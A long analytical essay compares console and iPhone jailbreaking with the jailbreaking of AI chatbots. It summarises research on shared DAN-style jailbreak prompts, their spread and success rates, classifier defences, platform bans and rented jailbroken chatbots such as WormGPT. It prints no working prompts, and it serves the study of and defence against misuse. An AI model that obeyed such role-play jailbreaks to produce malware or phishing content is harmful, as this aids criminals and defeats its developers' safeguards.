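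The Xbox One resisted piracy far longer than its predecessors. Tony Chen, a Microsoft engineer, said in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (2019) that people had modified every earlier console for piracy. He correctly said that the Xbox One had avoided this for nearly six years, but mistakenly said the same of the PlayStation 4. A public exploit in December 2017 had opened PlayStation 4 consoles running older software, and owners were soon playing copied games on them.

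The Xbox One and PlayStation 4 both went on sale in November 2013 and used AMD chips, but Sony offered hobbyists nothing like Microsoft's developer mode. But the PlayStation 4 also sold about twice as many units and had more exclusive games. A Hacker News commenter argues that pirates and cheats had little reason to attack the Xbox One because most of its games were also available on PCs. Nobody had broken the Xbox One even before developer mode arrived, 28 months after launch. Microsoft had promised such a mode in 2013, though, so some hobbyists may have been willing to wait.

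According to the abstract of RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft protected each layer of the Xbox One's software separately and changed the keys as it released updates, so breaking one version did not help with later ones. The console therefore came much closer to resisting "break-once, break everywhere" attacks than the original Xbox, where one secret opened every console.

In 2024 Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released a partial bypass called Collateral Damage. According to De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, it gave users control over the part of the console that runs apps, roughly what developer mode already gives them, and did not allow piracy. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) records that Microsoft patched the flaw and withdrew the app the bypass relied on.

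In March 2026, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen completely broke the Xbox One's security. He showed that carefully timed disturbances to the power supply could defeat the first code the console runs at startup. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026) reports that the method works only on the original 2013 model and needs several difficult hardware modifications. Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because the code is permanently built into the chip.

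Nobody has yet packaged the Xbox One exploit for ordinary users. TechSpot's *Hacker unveils exploit cracks unbreakable Xbox One silicon* compares it to the Reset Glitch Hack on the Xbox 360, which also began as a delicate electrical attack and which sellers later built into modchips. It is unclear whether anyone will make the effort for a console from 2013. Nobody could have used the bypass to copy games for most of the console's commercial life, and a publisher could not reasonably expect more from copy protection.

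Developer mode probably helped protect the Xbox One, but we can't separate its effect from those of the console's strong design and the overlap between its games and PC games, which also discouraged hacking. Gaasedelen's work suggests that skilled people have motives other than running homebrew. He described hacking the console as a task that many had written off as impossible, and that challenge alone is enough to attract some people.

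### Banning users and prosecuting sellers

Console makers that cannot remove a bypass can still penalize people for using it. In November 2009, around the release of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2*, Microsoft banned many modified Xbox 360s from its online service, Xbox Live. InformationWeek reported up to one million bans, while Microsoft confirmed only that it had banned a small percentage of the service's 20 million members. One million bans would be about 5% of members, and the share with modified consoles would be higher because Microsoft would not have caught everyone.

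Owners of banned consoles could still play offline, and many offered their consoles for sale. Other people continued to modify the drives. One commenter on *Playstation 3 Hacking* says that the developers kept producing versions meant to avoid a ban. The bans therefore made users choose between copied games and online play. This choice mattered most to people who had just bought a game to play with friends. Such bans only work for products that depend on the maker's servers, as AI chatbots now do.

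Nintendo has used similar bans. In May 2025 it changed its user agreement to let it permanently disable all or part of a modified console, and on 5 June it released the Switch 2. Within two weeks, owners reported that Nintendo had cut their consoles off from its online services after they used the MIG Flash, a cartridge that holds copies of several Switch games. Some said they had copied only games they owned. The consoles could still play ordinary cartridges but could not download games or updates. This limited their use of "game-key cards", which contain a licence to download a game rather than the game itself.

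Nintendo has not said how many consoles it restricted, so nobody can calculate what share of MIG users it caught. The Switch 2 sold more than 3.5 million units in its first four days, but we can't tell from that figure how many owners had the cartridge. A ban also stays with the console, so it can affect someone who buys it second-hand. One man lost access after playing used cartridges he had bought online, presumably because somebody had copied them first. Nintendo restored his access when he showed where he had got them.

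The most important American prosecution of console modifiers concerned Team Xecuter, a group that sold devices for the first Switch and earlier consoles. In April 2018, hobbyists led by Kate Temkin published an unfixable flaw in the main chip of early Switch models. Free homebrew software followed, and Team Xecuter sold a rival package that ran copied games. The free software's developer accused the group of taking his code, which would make this another case of pirates reusing hobbyists' work. But Team Xecuter had advertised a Switch product in January 2018, before the hobbyists published, so it may have found the flaw independently.

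In 2020 US prosecutors charged three people, including Gary Bowser, a Canadian who handled the group's publicity and customer relations. He pleaded guilty, and in February 2022 a judge in Seattle sentenced him to 40 months in prison. Bowser also agreed to pay Nintendo $4.5 million in restitution and another $10 million to settle a civil case. Prosecutors estimated that the group had cost game companies more than $65 million. Bowser said he had earned about $320,000 over seven years. The other two defendants, whom prosecutors described as the group's leader and its manufacturer, had not stood trial when Bowser was sentenced.

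The case ended Team Xecuter's business, and updates to its Switch software stopped. But the knowledge of how to make its modchips remained. Copies appeared in 2021 under another name, and in 2023 hobbyists worked out how to do the same job more cheaply, with a general-purpose chip that costs a few dollars. The prosecution may still have discouraged other sellers from building a recognisable brand. No published count of modified Switches is good enough to show whether their number fell.

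### One-step tools for the iPhone

Jailbreaking a phone means changing its system to run software the maker has not approved. By Steil's count, hackers first did this 11 days after the iPhone went on sale in June 2007. Apple did not open its App Store until July 2008, which gave them an obvious reason. In early 2008 Jay Freeman, a programmer in California, launched Cydia, an unofficial store for jailbroken phones.

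The early methods were awkward, but packaged tools soon made them easy to use. With JailbreakMe, which first appeared in October 2007, a user only had to visit a website on the phone. Nicholas Allegra, a teenager known as comex, released new versions in August 2010 and July 2011, and more than a million people used the July 2011 version within weeks. Criminals could have used the same flaws to take over phones, so Allegra also offered a fix, and for a few days owners of jailbroken phones could be safer than other users.

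Jailbreaking reached its largest recorded scale with evasi0n, which four hackers released on 4 February 2013. The program combined exploits for at least five flaws in Apple's software, but users didn't need to know about any of them. They connected the phone to a computer, ran the program and waited about five minutes. Jay Freeman, who created Cydia, an app store for jailbroken devices, told Forbes that people had used evasi0n on nearly seven million devices in four days. By early March he counted about 23 million devices with Cydia.

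These figures come from the software's contact with Cydia's servers, which makes them better than download counts. Apple had sold about 500 million iPhones, iPads and iPod touches by January 2013, so Cydia was on fewer than 5% of them. In 2009 Freeman had put the share at about 10%, or 4 million out of 40 million. The two counts may not cover the same thing, and both totals include devices that people had stopped using. Still, the figures suggest that jailbreaking was already becoming less common among Apple's customers while the number of jailbroken devices grew.

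In July 2010 the Librarian of Congress exempted phone jailbreaking from the US ban on circumvention, over Apple's objections. As Seltzer points out, the exemption did not cover suppliers, and neither did the one for film clips. The writers of the programs that nearly every owner needed therefore had no protection. In practice this made little difference, because volunteers gave the main tools away and Apple did not sue them. The Librarian refused a similar exemption for game consoles in 2012, largely because of the risk of piracy.

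### Why jailbreaking shrank

Cydia stopped taking payments in December 2018. Freeman said that it was losing money, and two of the best-known collections of Cydia software had already closed the year before. People have proposed several explanations for the decline, and the most familiar is that Apple became faster at repairing flaws. The dates do not really support it:

| Tool | Released | What the user did | Days until Apple's fix |
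|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakMe 2.0 | 1 August 2010 | Visited a website | 10 |
| JailbreakMe 3.0 | 6 July 2011 | Visited a website | 9 |
| evasi0n | 4 February 2013 | Ran a program on a computer | 43 |
| Pangu9 | 14 October 2015 | Ran a program on a computer | 7 |
| unc0ver 5.0 | 23 May 2020 | Installed an app from a computer | 9 |

In 2010, Apple was already fixing jailbreaks within ten days. The evasi0n jailbreak lasted unusually long, which probably contributed to its record numbers. The fixes became easier to install from late 2011, when phones could download updates without a computer. Apple also stopped owners from going back to older versions, so someone who updated by mistake could lose a jailbreak for good.

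A better technical explanation is that Apple made its phones harder to jailbreak. People looking for jailbreaks had to combine more flaws, and for the first time in this history, bypasses were becoming harder to use as well as harder to find. From 2016, most new jailbreaks stopped working when the phone restarted, and the user had to run the tool again. Many also required the user to reinstall an app every seven days.

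People who found iPhone flaws could earn more by selling them privately than by releasing a free jailbreak. In 2012, Forbes reported prices of up to $250,000 for an iPhone exploit. Zerodium, a company that bought exploits to resell to governments, offered $1 million for a remote iPhone jailbreak in 2015 and up to $2 million in 2019. Apple began paying for reports of flaws in 2016, with a maximum of $200,000, which it raised to $1 million in 2019. A team that gave away a jailbreak was giving up a large sum and also showing Apple which flaws to fix.

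Employers competed for the people who could find exploitable flaws. Apple hired Allegra as an intern in 2011, weeks after the release of JailbreakMe 3.0. David Wang, one of the four people behind evasi0n, later worked for Azimuth Security, an Australian-founded firm that sold exploits to governments. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that Wang had helped the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Because so few people had this skill, hiring a few of them could have a large effect.

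Prices and jobs explain why people who found exploits stopped publishing them, but exploits were not necessarily scarce. In May 2020, Zerodium announced that it would stop buying several kinds of iPhone exploit for a few months because it had too many. At least that year, people were finding flaws and selling them privately.

The remaining explanation is that most users no longer needed a jailbreak. Apple added copy and paste in 2009, a better notification system in 2011, quick access to settings in 2013, and third-party keyboards in 2014. Jailbreakers already had versions of all of these. In 2015 Apple also began letting anyone with a free account install their own apps on their own phone, a limited equivalent of Microsoft's developer mode, although the apps expired after a week. Freeman, who had a commercial interest in promoting jailbreaking, told Motherboard in 2017 that it had once provided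 features good enough to justify owning the phone, but now offered only minor changes.

The checkm8 flaw provides a rough test of the rival explanations. A researcher called axi0mX published it in September 2019, and it affected every iPhone from the 4S of 2011 to the iPhone X of 2017. A free jailbreak based on it, checkra1n, followed in November. If fast patches and private sales had been the main obstacles, jailbreaking should have recovered, because Apple could not patch this flaw and no buyer could keep it private once it was published. No published count suggests that jailbreaking returned to near its 2013 numbers.

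Checkra1n is an imperfect test because it needed a computer after every restart and did not work on the newest phones. Still, hundreds of millions of people had owned a vulnerable iPhone, and few seem to have been interested. Private sales, better defences and hiring were probably the main reasons that fewer new jailbreaks appeared. When a durable jailbreak did appear, the mass audience did not come back, most likely because Apple had adopted the features people wanted.

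## Jailbreak prompts shared on public forums

ChatGPT users began sharing jailbreaks almost as soon as OpenAI released the chatbot in November 2022. These are usually a few paragraphs of ordinary English. A user copies one from a forum, pastes it into ChatGPT and adds a request that the chatbot would otherwise refuse. Early Xbox owners had to solder 31 wires, and users of hypervisor bypasses had to switch off some of their computer's defences. A jailbreak prompt needs no tools and is free to copy, so it is the easiest packaged bypass to share and use so far.

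A jailbreak prompt is also the easiest bypass to alter. Few people who bought a modchip could have improved it, but anyone who can read a prompt can reword it and post the result. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, point out that people had never before been able to hack a computer in everyday language, and that most people who can read the answer can judge whether the attempt worked. The second point is true of a rude joke or a fake news story, but a novice who asks about chemistry cannot tell a correct answer from a confidently worded wrong one.

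The best-known family of jailbreak prompts is called "Do Anything Now", or DAN. In these role-play prompts, the user asks the chatbot to answer as a character with no rules. Users kept writing new versions, and imitators gave the character other names.

### What people shared in 2022 and 2023

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) give the fullest history of this period in *Do Anything Now*. They collected 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023, and counted 1,405 of them, about 9%, as jailbreaks. The prompts came from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Reddit supplied 425 of the jailbreaks, Discord 469 and the websites 509.

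The researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels, such as a tag on a post or its appearance in a forum devoted to jailbreaking, and then checked samples by hand. They missed prompts that people sent privately or posted on services outside their search, such as Telegram and 4chan. They also counted only the prompts and the accounts that posted them, so they could not measure how many people the prompts reached.

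The labels were also imprecise. *JailbreaksOverTime* reused the data and found that only about 900 of the 2,674 prompts labeled as jailbreaks were universal, meaning they would work with any request. Another 1,036, all from the website FlowGPT, were single-purpose role-play scenarios, often long stories meant to draw explicit content from poorly protected models. The original study had only 1,405 jailbreaks, so its proportions may differ. Still, many of the prompts counted as jailbreaks would have been useless to someone seeking help with a crime.

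Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared a single prompt, which Shen and colleagues take as a sign that amateurs did most of the sharing. Commenters often argued about whether a prompt worked at all. Only 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days, and they shared nine each on average. The busiest account posted 36 prompts on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

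Those 28 accounts therefore shared about 250 prompts, less than a fifth of the total. This seems to be a much broader effort than the one against DVDs, where three people did the original work. However, someone who posted one prompt may have copied it from elsewhere, and the data cannot show how many of the 803 account holders had found a jailbreak themselves.

To trace how prompts developed, the researchers compared the wording of every pair and sorted similar prompts into 131 groups. About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. A typical small group appeared in two places, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger groups averaged seven places, 24 accounts and 208 days. They suggest that people passed on the prompts that worked and forgot the rest. That is plausible, but luck could produce a similar pattern, because more people will copy and modify a prompt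 that reaches a big forum early.

Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord. The original DAN group surfaced on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Websites came last, with an average lag of 23 days. One group took far longer to spread, reaching the websites 109 days after Discord and Reddit after 142 days. Members had explicitly asked one another not to post its prompts publicly, to avoid detection. They accepted a smaller audience so that the prompts would last longer.

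From September 2023, websites supplied about three-quarters of new jailbreak prompts. Users had begun to publish prompts there already combined with a model, so visitors didn't have to paste anything, and increasingly used the forums to advertise them. Shen and colleagues describe this as a migration from forums to websites. But the role-play scenarios that *JailbreaksOverTime* discarded all came from FlowGPT, the largest of the websites. Part of the apparent migration may therefore have been a boom in explicit fiction, and universal jailbreaks may have moved less than the totals suggest.

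### Whether the prompts worked, and for how long

Shen and colleagues also tested 55 of the prompts, five from each of the larger groups. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, and asked every question five times. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions with no jailbreak, 69% with an average jailbreak, and nearly all of them with the best one. The questions included requests for legal advice, financial advice and political campaign material, which the model often supplied without a jailbreak.

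Prompts written for ChatGPT also worked on other companies' models. The most effective one got PaLM 2, a Google model, to answer 91% of the questions. This failure is wider than the one Biddle and colleagues called "break once, break everywhere", which covered only copies of the same product.

Five jailbreak prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. The tests used versions of the models frozen in March 2023, so the oldest prompt may have stopped working on the live chatbot well before the 240 days were up.

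OpenAI fixed much of the problem. On the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. The most effective prompts still worked on 48% of the questions, and rewording a tenth of the text raised that figure to 86%. The new safeguard seems to have depended partly on familiar wording, so it did more to stop people who pasted old prompts than people who could rework them, at least until somebody posted a reworked version.

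The prompts also grew longer during 2023, with peaks in the three months when OpenAI released updated models. They averaged 555 tokens, or roughly 400 words. Three peaks are too few to prove that the updates forced people to write longer prompts. If the updates did, only the writers had more work to do, because a long prompt is as easy to paste as a short one.

The early prompts have since become much less effective. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that DAN prompts had lower success rates in its later tests of consumer AI apps. People on criminal forums report that jailbreaks now last only days.

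### How one prompt replaced another

JailbreakChat, a website that ran from early 2023, let visitors vote for jailbreaks that worked and against those that did not. It listed the prompts by net votes. *JailbreaksOverTime* uses 188 saved copies of the site, from February to December 2023, to track 76 universal jailbreaks.

The researchers simulated novices and experienced users choosing prompts at random. A novice's chance of picking a prompt was proportional to its net votes, and an experienced user's chance was proportional to how fast it was currently gaining votes. Suppose an older prompt has 900 votes and gains one a day, and a newer prompt has 100 votes and gains nine a day. Novices would pick the older prompt 90% of the time and experienced users 10% of the time. Each type of user makes half the choices in the simulation, so the two prompts would be equally likely to be chosen that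 day.

In the simulated record, different prompts dominate at different times in the year. Real users' preferences probably changed too, since the votes did, but the exact curves depend on the assumed mix of users. The curves are also a poor guide to how quickly a prompt caught on, because the researchers treated the day of its biggest surge in votes as the day it first appeared and discarded everything earlier.

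They then used the record to test a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those it judges harmful. A classifier trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. When they retrained it every week on its own past judgements, it missed 0.3% over the whole period and wrongly flagged one harmless request in a thousand. They conclude that universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough for a defender to keep up without people labelling new examples.

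This is encouraging for companies that run their own models, though the test was fairly easy. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the data came from the same 76 prompts, each combined with a different request. The researchers also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or try to get around it, whereas some real jailbreakers edit a prompt when it stops working.

The same study gives a rare hint of how often people used these prompts. The researchers took roughly 19,700 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a public chatbot, as examples of harmless requests. They found 54 universal jailbreaks among them, about one in 365. This is a minimum, because they looked closely only at requests that drew a harmful answer from another model.

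*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) reports a much higher figure. It classifies about 5% of 2.2 million conversations as jailbreak attempts, a third of them successful. However, it counts any conversation in which software rated the user's words as toxic, whatever the user intended. This could include people who only swore at a chatbot and miss people who politely pasted in a jailbreak. The main finding, that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversation, may therefore mostly show that rude messages are no more complex than polite ones.

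Creo and colleagues also found that the chatbot's answers in the WildChat conversations became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way, although the users' messages did not change. They attribute this to an update of the model.

### How much skill a person needs without a shared prompt

Shared prompts matter less if most people can write their own. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Don't Listen To Me* by asking 92 people to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. Half had rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking at five or lower out of ten. The study calls them "novices" and the other half "experts". Participants received no example jailbreaks and could try as often as they liked.

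The researchers conclude that people often succeeded regardless of expertise, but experts were more likely to get a detailed story and to succeed in several ways. Some novices failed on every attempt. Simply asking for the story never worked, though 39 of the 46 novices tried it, compared with 11 of the 46 experts. Other novices invented approaches absent from the researchers' collection of online prompts. Half the participants could also ask ChatGPT for help, but this made no statistically significant difference.

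Expertise therefore helped but was not essential, and much of it seems to have come from the forums. At least 41 of the experts imitated jailbreaks already in circulation, often down to particular keywords, so part of their advantage over the novices came from having seen other people's prompts.

The task was also easy, because a fake news story needs no domain skill and GPT-3.5 had only light safeguards against it in 2023. Protection now varies greatly by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that professional testers needed five hours to find a jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. An ordinary user might still find their own way to get a fake news story, but would probably have to wait for someone else's jailbreak for the best-protected subjects.

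### Why jailbreakers give their work away

In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people who took part in the early jailbreaking scene. They started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each to suggest others. The participants included employees of Microsoft and Google, academics, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm.

Most of the jailbreakers in the 2025 version of *Summon a demon and bind it* said they did it out of curiosity or for fun, in their own time. One described wondering whether a model would do something and then getting "trapped for an hour or two" trying to make it happen. Some also hoped to benefit the public by exposing weaknesses. The jailbreakers borrowed ideas from one another and were careful to give credit, which encouraged people to publish. A few enthusiasts built collections that AI developers consulted,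 because the companies urgently needed people who could find these flaws.

These motives resemble those of the console hackers who wanted to run Linux, and the evidence has the same weakness. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The researchers also chose people who shared their work openly, so the sample probably missed anyone who kept jailbreaks private or sold them. The interviews took place within two months of ChatGPT's release, before much of a market could develop.

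The motive of the person who finds a jailbreak does not limit what later users do with it. An extremist can paste in a prompt a day after someone else published it as a joke. *Say it's only fictional* (Molas and Lopes, 2024), a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, describes jailbreaking by the far right.

People who find jailbreaks and want to help the developers may also have practical reasons to publish them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that most existing reporting channels require overly broad confidentiality agreements, and that companies judge reports by unexplained criteria. Someone who mainly wants recognition from other enthusiasts will find posting on a forum more rewarding than reporting to the company.

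### Reddit's ban

The Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it in 2023. It had more than 229,000 by December 2025, when Reddit banned it. PiunikaWeb (2025), a technology news site, reports that members received no warning. Reddit's notice cited Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit. Some users guessed that Reddit wanted to protect its deals to supply data to AI companies, but Reddit did not give that reason in the notice.

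At about the same time, X, formerly Twitter, published new terms of service that would take effect on 15 January 2026. The terms prohibited jailbreaking, along with "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" meant to override safety controls, and allowed X to close the accounts of users who broke them. PiunikaWeb also mentions that GitHub, a site for sharing code, was removing collections of jailbreaks, and suggests that the platforms were coordinating. The article's only evidence for this is the timing.

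Displaced members moved to Discord servers, and some took their prompts to decentralised platforms, where no single company can remove them. Nobody appears to have published data on how many moved or whether jailbreaking declined. Researchers have measured the effects of Reddit's bans on some other communities, but jailbreakers may behave differently because they can keep using a prompt without returning to a forum.

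In 2023 the forum supplied 225 of the 1,405 jailbreaks in the collection of Shen and colleagues, or 16%, and the larger groups of prompts each appeared in about seven places. If that was still roughly true in 2025, banning the forum would not have removed many prompts from circulation. However, its share may have risen as its membership grew, and many of its members might not look for a replacement.

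The ban probably had more effect on casual users. Anyone could come across a Reddit forum through a search engine, but a newcomer to a Discord server needs an invitation link. Seltzer predicted that media piracy would similarly give up mass reach for persistence. The ban may also have made defenders' work harder, because OpenAI's staff and academic researchers could read r/ChatGPTJailbreak as easily as its members could. A jailbreak that circulates only among invited members may survive longer because fewer defenders see it.

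### Where sharing happens now

By 2026, jailbreakers were using different platforms for different purposes, according to Open Measures, a company that tracks activity on fringe websites. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* summarises its findings. People discover jailbreaks on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and work together on new ones on Discord. Sellers use Telegram, a messaging service. Jailbreakers also advertise on X, in posts that often link to Discord. Ryan Aliapoulios, who wrote the research, describes jailbreaking as a former niche interest that now has "its own division of labor".

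Some of this division predates the Reddit ban. In 2023, jailbreakers were already refining prompts on Discord, and some kept them off public sites. The larger change is that people now sell prompts, which barely comes up in the interviews from ChatGPT's first two months. Stevens, in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt*, also finds that jailbreak activity was spread across forums, GitHub, Telegram and private messages between July 2025 and July 2026. Stevens recalls that many of the early copied prompts were unverified and often failed, which would give buyers a reason to pay for tested ones.

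Open Measures and Bitsight, Stevens's employer, both sell services for monitoring such threats, so they have an interest in finding them. Open Measures also concentrates on fringe platforms and might have paid little attention to Reddit anyway, so Reddit's absence from its list is weak evidence that the ban worked. The Telegram example in the IT Brew article concerns stolen company data and has no clear connection with jailbreaks.

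X's new terms do not seem to have driven jailbreakers away, since they were apparently still advertising there after the terms took effect. Aliapoulios cautions that this is more a subjective interpretation than a result from the data.

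## Attack tools and jailbroken chatbots sold to unskilled buyers

Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum has the whole method, but has to find another when it stops working. Many criminal sellers instead keep the method on their own servers and rent out access to the tool or chatbot, so a customer needs only a login and some money. The seller replaces bypasses that stop working, which lets a service keep running even if each one lasts only a few days. But when the service closes, all its customers lose it at once, whereas nobody could take back the DVD-decryption program DeCSS from the people who had downloaded it.

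### Booters

The best-documented market is for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a computer with traffic until it drops off the internet. Websites called booters carry out these attacks for a fee, and researchers have counted the attacks for years. Booters show what happens when sellers take over the technical work, although their attacks are not strictly bypasses, because they overwhelm the target without getting past a protection.

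*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) reports that a month's subscription to a booter service, which sells denial-of-service attacks, typically costs $10 to $20. That buys attacks big enough to disconnect a home or a website without specialist protection. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) mentions teenagers who disrupt online exams at their schools and players who knock opponents out of games. Many customers wrongly believe that using these services is legal, and many operators started out as customers.

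The database of vDOS, one of the larger booters, leaked in 2016 and listed tens of thousands of users and more than 150,000 attacks. The journalist Brian Krebs reported that the operators of vDOS had made more than $600,000 in two years.

Some booters take orders and pass them to a larger booter instead of running their own attacks. When police closed Webstresser, then the largest, in April 2018, several small booters disappeared too, apparently because they had been reselling its attacks. The large booters also need people to keep their servers running. The researchers describe this work as tedious and low-status in slides for a talk also called *Booting the booters*, and suggest that police target the people who do it.

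### How the researchers counted attacks

Collier and colleagues studied which police actions reduced booter attacks. Victims report few of these attacks, so the researchers used two other counts.

The first came from decoys. Booters often bounce traffic off badly configured machines by sending them small requests, forged so that the much larger replies go to the victim. The researchers ran decoys that posed as such machines, typically about 65 at a time. They recorded an attack when any decoy received more than five packets naming the same victim, and treated it as over after 15 minutes without another packet. A comparison with part of Webstresser's own log showed that the decoys had seen 97% of the attacks that used three common methods, but only a third of all its attacks that bounced traffic off other machines.

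For the second count, the researchers recorded the running totals that about 150 booters displayed on their own websites, probably as advertising. Operators can lie about these totals. One started its counter at 150,000, and the researchers excluded another whose totals were regularly multiples of 1,000. The two counts were only moderately correlated from week to week (0.47), but both fell sharply at the same times.

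The researchers then fitted a model to the decoys' weekly totals from June 2016 to April 2019:

log(expected attacks) = *a* + 0.010 × week + seasonal adjustment + *b*

Here *a* is a constant, and *b* is zero except during an unexplained drop. The trend is growth of about 1% in attacks each week. During the drop that began in December 2018, *b* was −0.393. Since *e* to the power of −0.393 is about 0.68, attacks were 32% below the expected level.

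| Event | Effect on attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closed its booter section, October 2016 | 30% fewer | 13 weeks |
| British court sentenced a teenager over vDOS, December 2017 | 24% fewer | 3 weeks |
| British police ran warning adverts, December 2017 to June 2018 | Growth stopped in Britain | 7 or 8 months |
| Police closed Webstresser, April 2018 | 21% fewer | 3 weeks |
| US court sentenced one of the men behind Mirai, October 2018 | 40% fewer | 8 weeks |
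| FBI seized 15 booter web addresses, December 2018 | 32% fewer | 10 weeks |

Collier and colleagues first looked for drops and then matched them to events, except for the adverts, which they analysed separately. All five drops occurred around the time of a widely reported event. But the researchers' timeline has 13 events in less than three years, so one or two of the matches could be coincidence. They also warn that the drops may have unknown causes.

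### What arrests, seizures and adverts did

Arrests and court cases had the least consistent effects. The deepest drop in the table followed a sentencing over Mirai, a network of hijacked devices used in some of the largest attacks of 2016, but other events may have disrupted the market that autumn. Other well-publicised cases had no detectable effect, including that of a British teenager whose booter had reportedly carried out 1.7 million attacks.

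In December 2016, police in 13 countries arrested 34 people in an operation against booter users. The arrests came during the 13 weeks of reduced attacks after HackForums, a large hacking forum, closed its booter section, so the model can't separate the effect of the arrests from that of the closure.

Closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, even when it was the market leader. After Webstresser was closed, attacks began to fall two weeks later and stayed down for three weeks. Meanwhile, attacks on the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, probably in revenge.

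Broader actions had longer-lasting effects. Customers had found and compared booters on HackForums until its owner closed that section after a call from an FBI agent. In December 2018 the FBI arrested three operators and seized addresses belonging to many booters at once. This took seven services offline, including two of the three largest. Attacks did not start growing again until March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. The surviving large booter ended up with about 60% of the market, which would make it a tempting target for the next operation.

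Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied the same seizures using traffic data from internet providers. They also found only a temporary fall, and saw one booter quickly resume business at a new address. Their estimate of the fall was smaller. Collier and colleagues suggest this is because the model in *DDoS Hide & Seek* covered only October to January and so could not allow for the usual seasonal pattern.

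The adverts were the cheapest measure and may have worked best. Britain's National Crime Agency (NCA) paid for Google adverts warning people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets had been rising through 2017 but levelled off during the campaign, while attacks on American targets rose faster than before. According to Vu and colleagues, the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

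This comparison has a gap, because the adverts reached people in Britain while the decoys counted victims there. Collier and colleagues assume that the two largely overlap, since most victims seem to be game players and people tend to play when others in their time zone do. That assumption is plausible. The sentencing that December is unlikely to explain a pause of more than six months. Collier and colleagues think the adverts undermined the common belief that using a booter is more or less legal, and so kept newcomers from starting. But growth resumed a few months after the campaign ended, and Vu and colleagues report that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed, short-lived effects.

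Police began a larger operation in December 2022, when they seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, which took half the market offline. They seized another 13 addresses in May 2023. The NCA also set up fake booters that warned anyone who registered. More than half of the sites seized in the first round returned, typically within a day, and all of those seized in the second returned, typically within two days. Vu and colleagues found that the returning sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visitors, so many customers apparently did not follow them to their new addresses. Yet the first round cut attacks worldwide by only 20% to 40%, for about six weeks at most, and the second hardly reduced them. The customers responsible for most of the attacks either found the new sites or moved to other booters.

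### WormGPT and its imitators

In 2023 sellers began renting out chatbots in much the same way. WormGPT appeared that July for about €109 a month. Its sellers promised that it would not refuse to write malicious software or phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords. They advertised it on HackForums, which had banned booters seven years earlier.

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports finding 25 adverts for 14 services like this, from 11 sellers, in a search of 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums. The number of adverts rose from two to 12 during July and August 2023. The services cost up to $199 a month, compared with $399 for a piece of conventional malicious software.

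Buying from criminals was unreliable. The researchers obtained nine of the services, two of them as free samples. They also paid for three others, including WormGPT and its rival FraudGPT, but never received access. Other customers made the same complaint. A fourth seller became suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them.

The services that did work contained little new, and mostly resold what other people had made. Several ran on OpenAI's ordinary models, sometimes with a jailbreak prompt added, and others seem to have used a freely available model without safeguards.

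The chatbot services also depended on suppliers they did not control. By March 2024 only four of the nine were still available. Two had stopped because their websites had shut down, and three because OpenAI had retired the old models they used, probably without meaning to close the services. A booter operator whose web address is seized can move to a new one in a day, but a chatbot seller who loses a model has to find another and get past its safeguards.

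WormGPT's income gives a rough idea of its reach. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments worth $28,325 to two of its cryptocurrency addresses between 20 July and 12 September 2023. They call this sum "staggering", but the payments came from at most 84 customers, though the sellers may have had other addresses. By comparison, tens of thousands of people had used vDOS. At least some of WormGPT's customers got nothing for their money. The service closed soon after these payments, and its sellers blamed pressure from the media, which had written about it far more than its sales seem to have justified.

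Free versions may have reached more people. Lin and colleagues also found 198 public chatbots on FlowGPT and Poe, a similar site run by Quora, that would produce malicious code, phishing emails or scam websites. Those on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses, compared with 3,846 for a sample of other popular chatbots there.

The researchers first narrowed their search with software that detects sexual and other unsuitable text, then counted a chatbot as malicious if it gave a usable answer to at least one harmful request in three attempts. FlowGPT was full of explicit role-play, so many uses of these chatbots could have come from people with no interest in cybercrime. Most of the chatbots were still available in March 2024, months after the researchers reported them.

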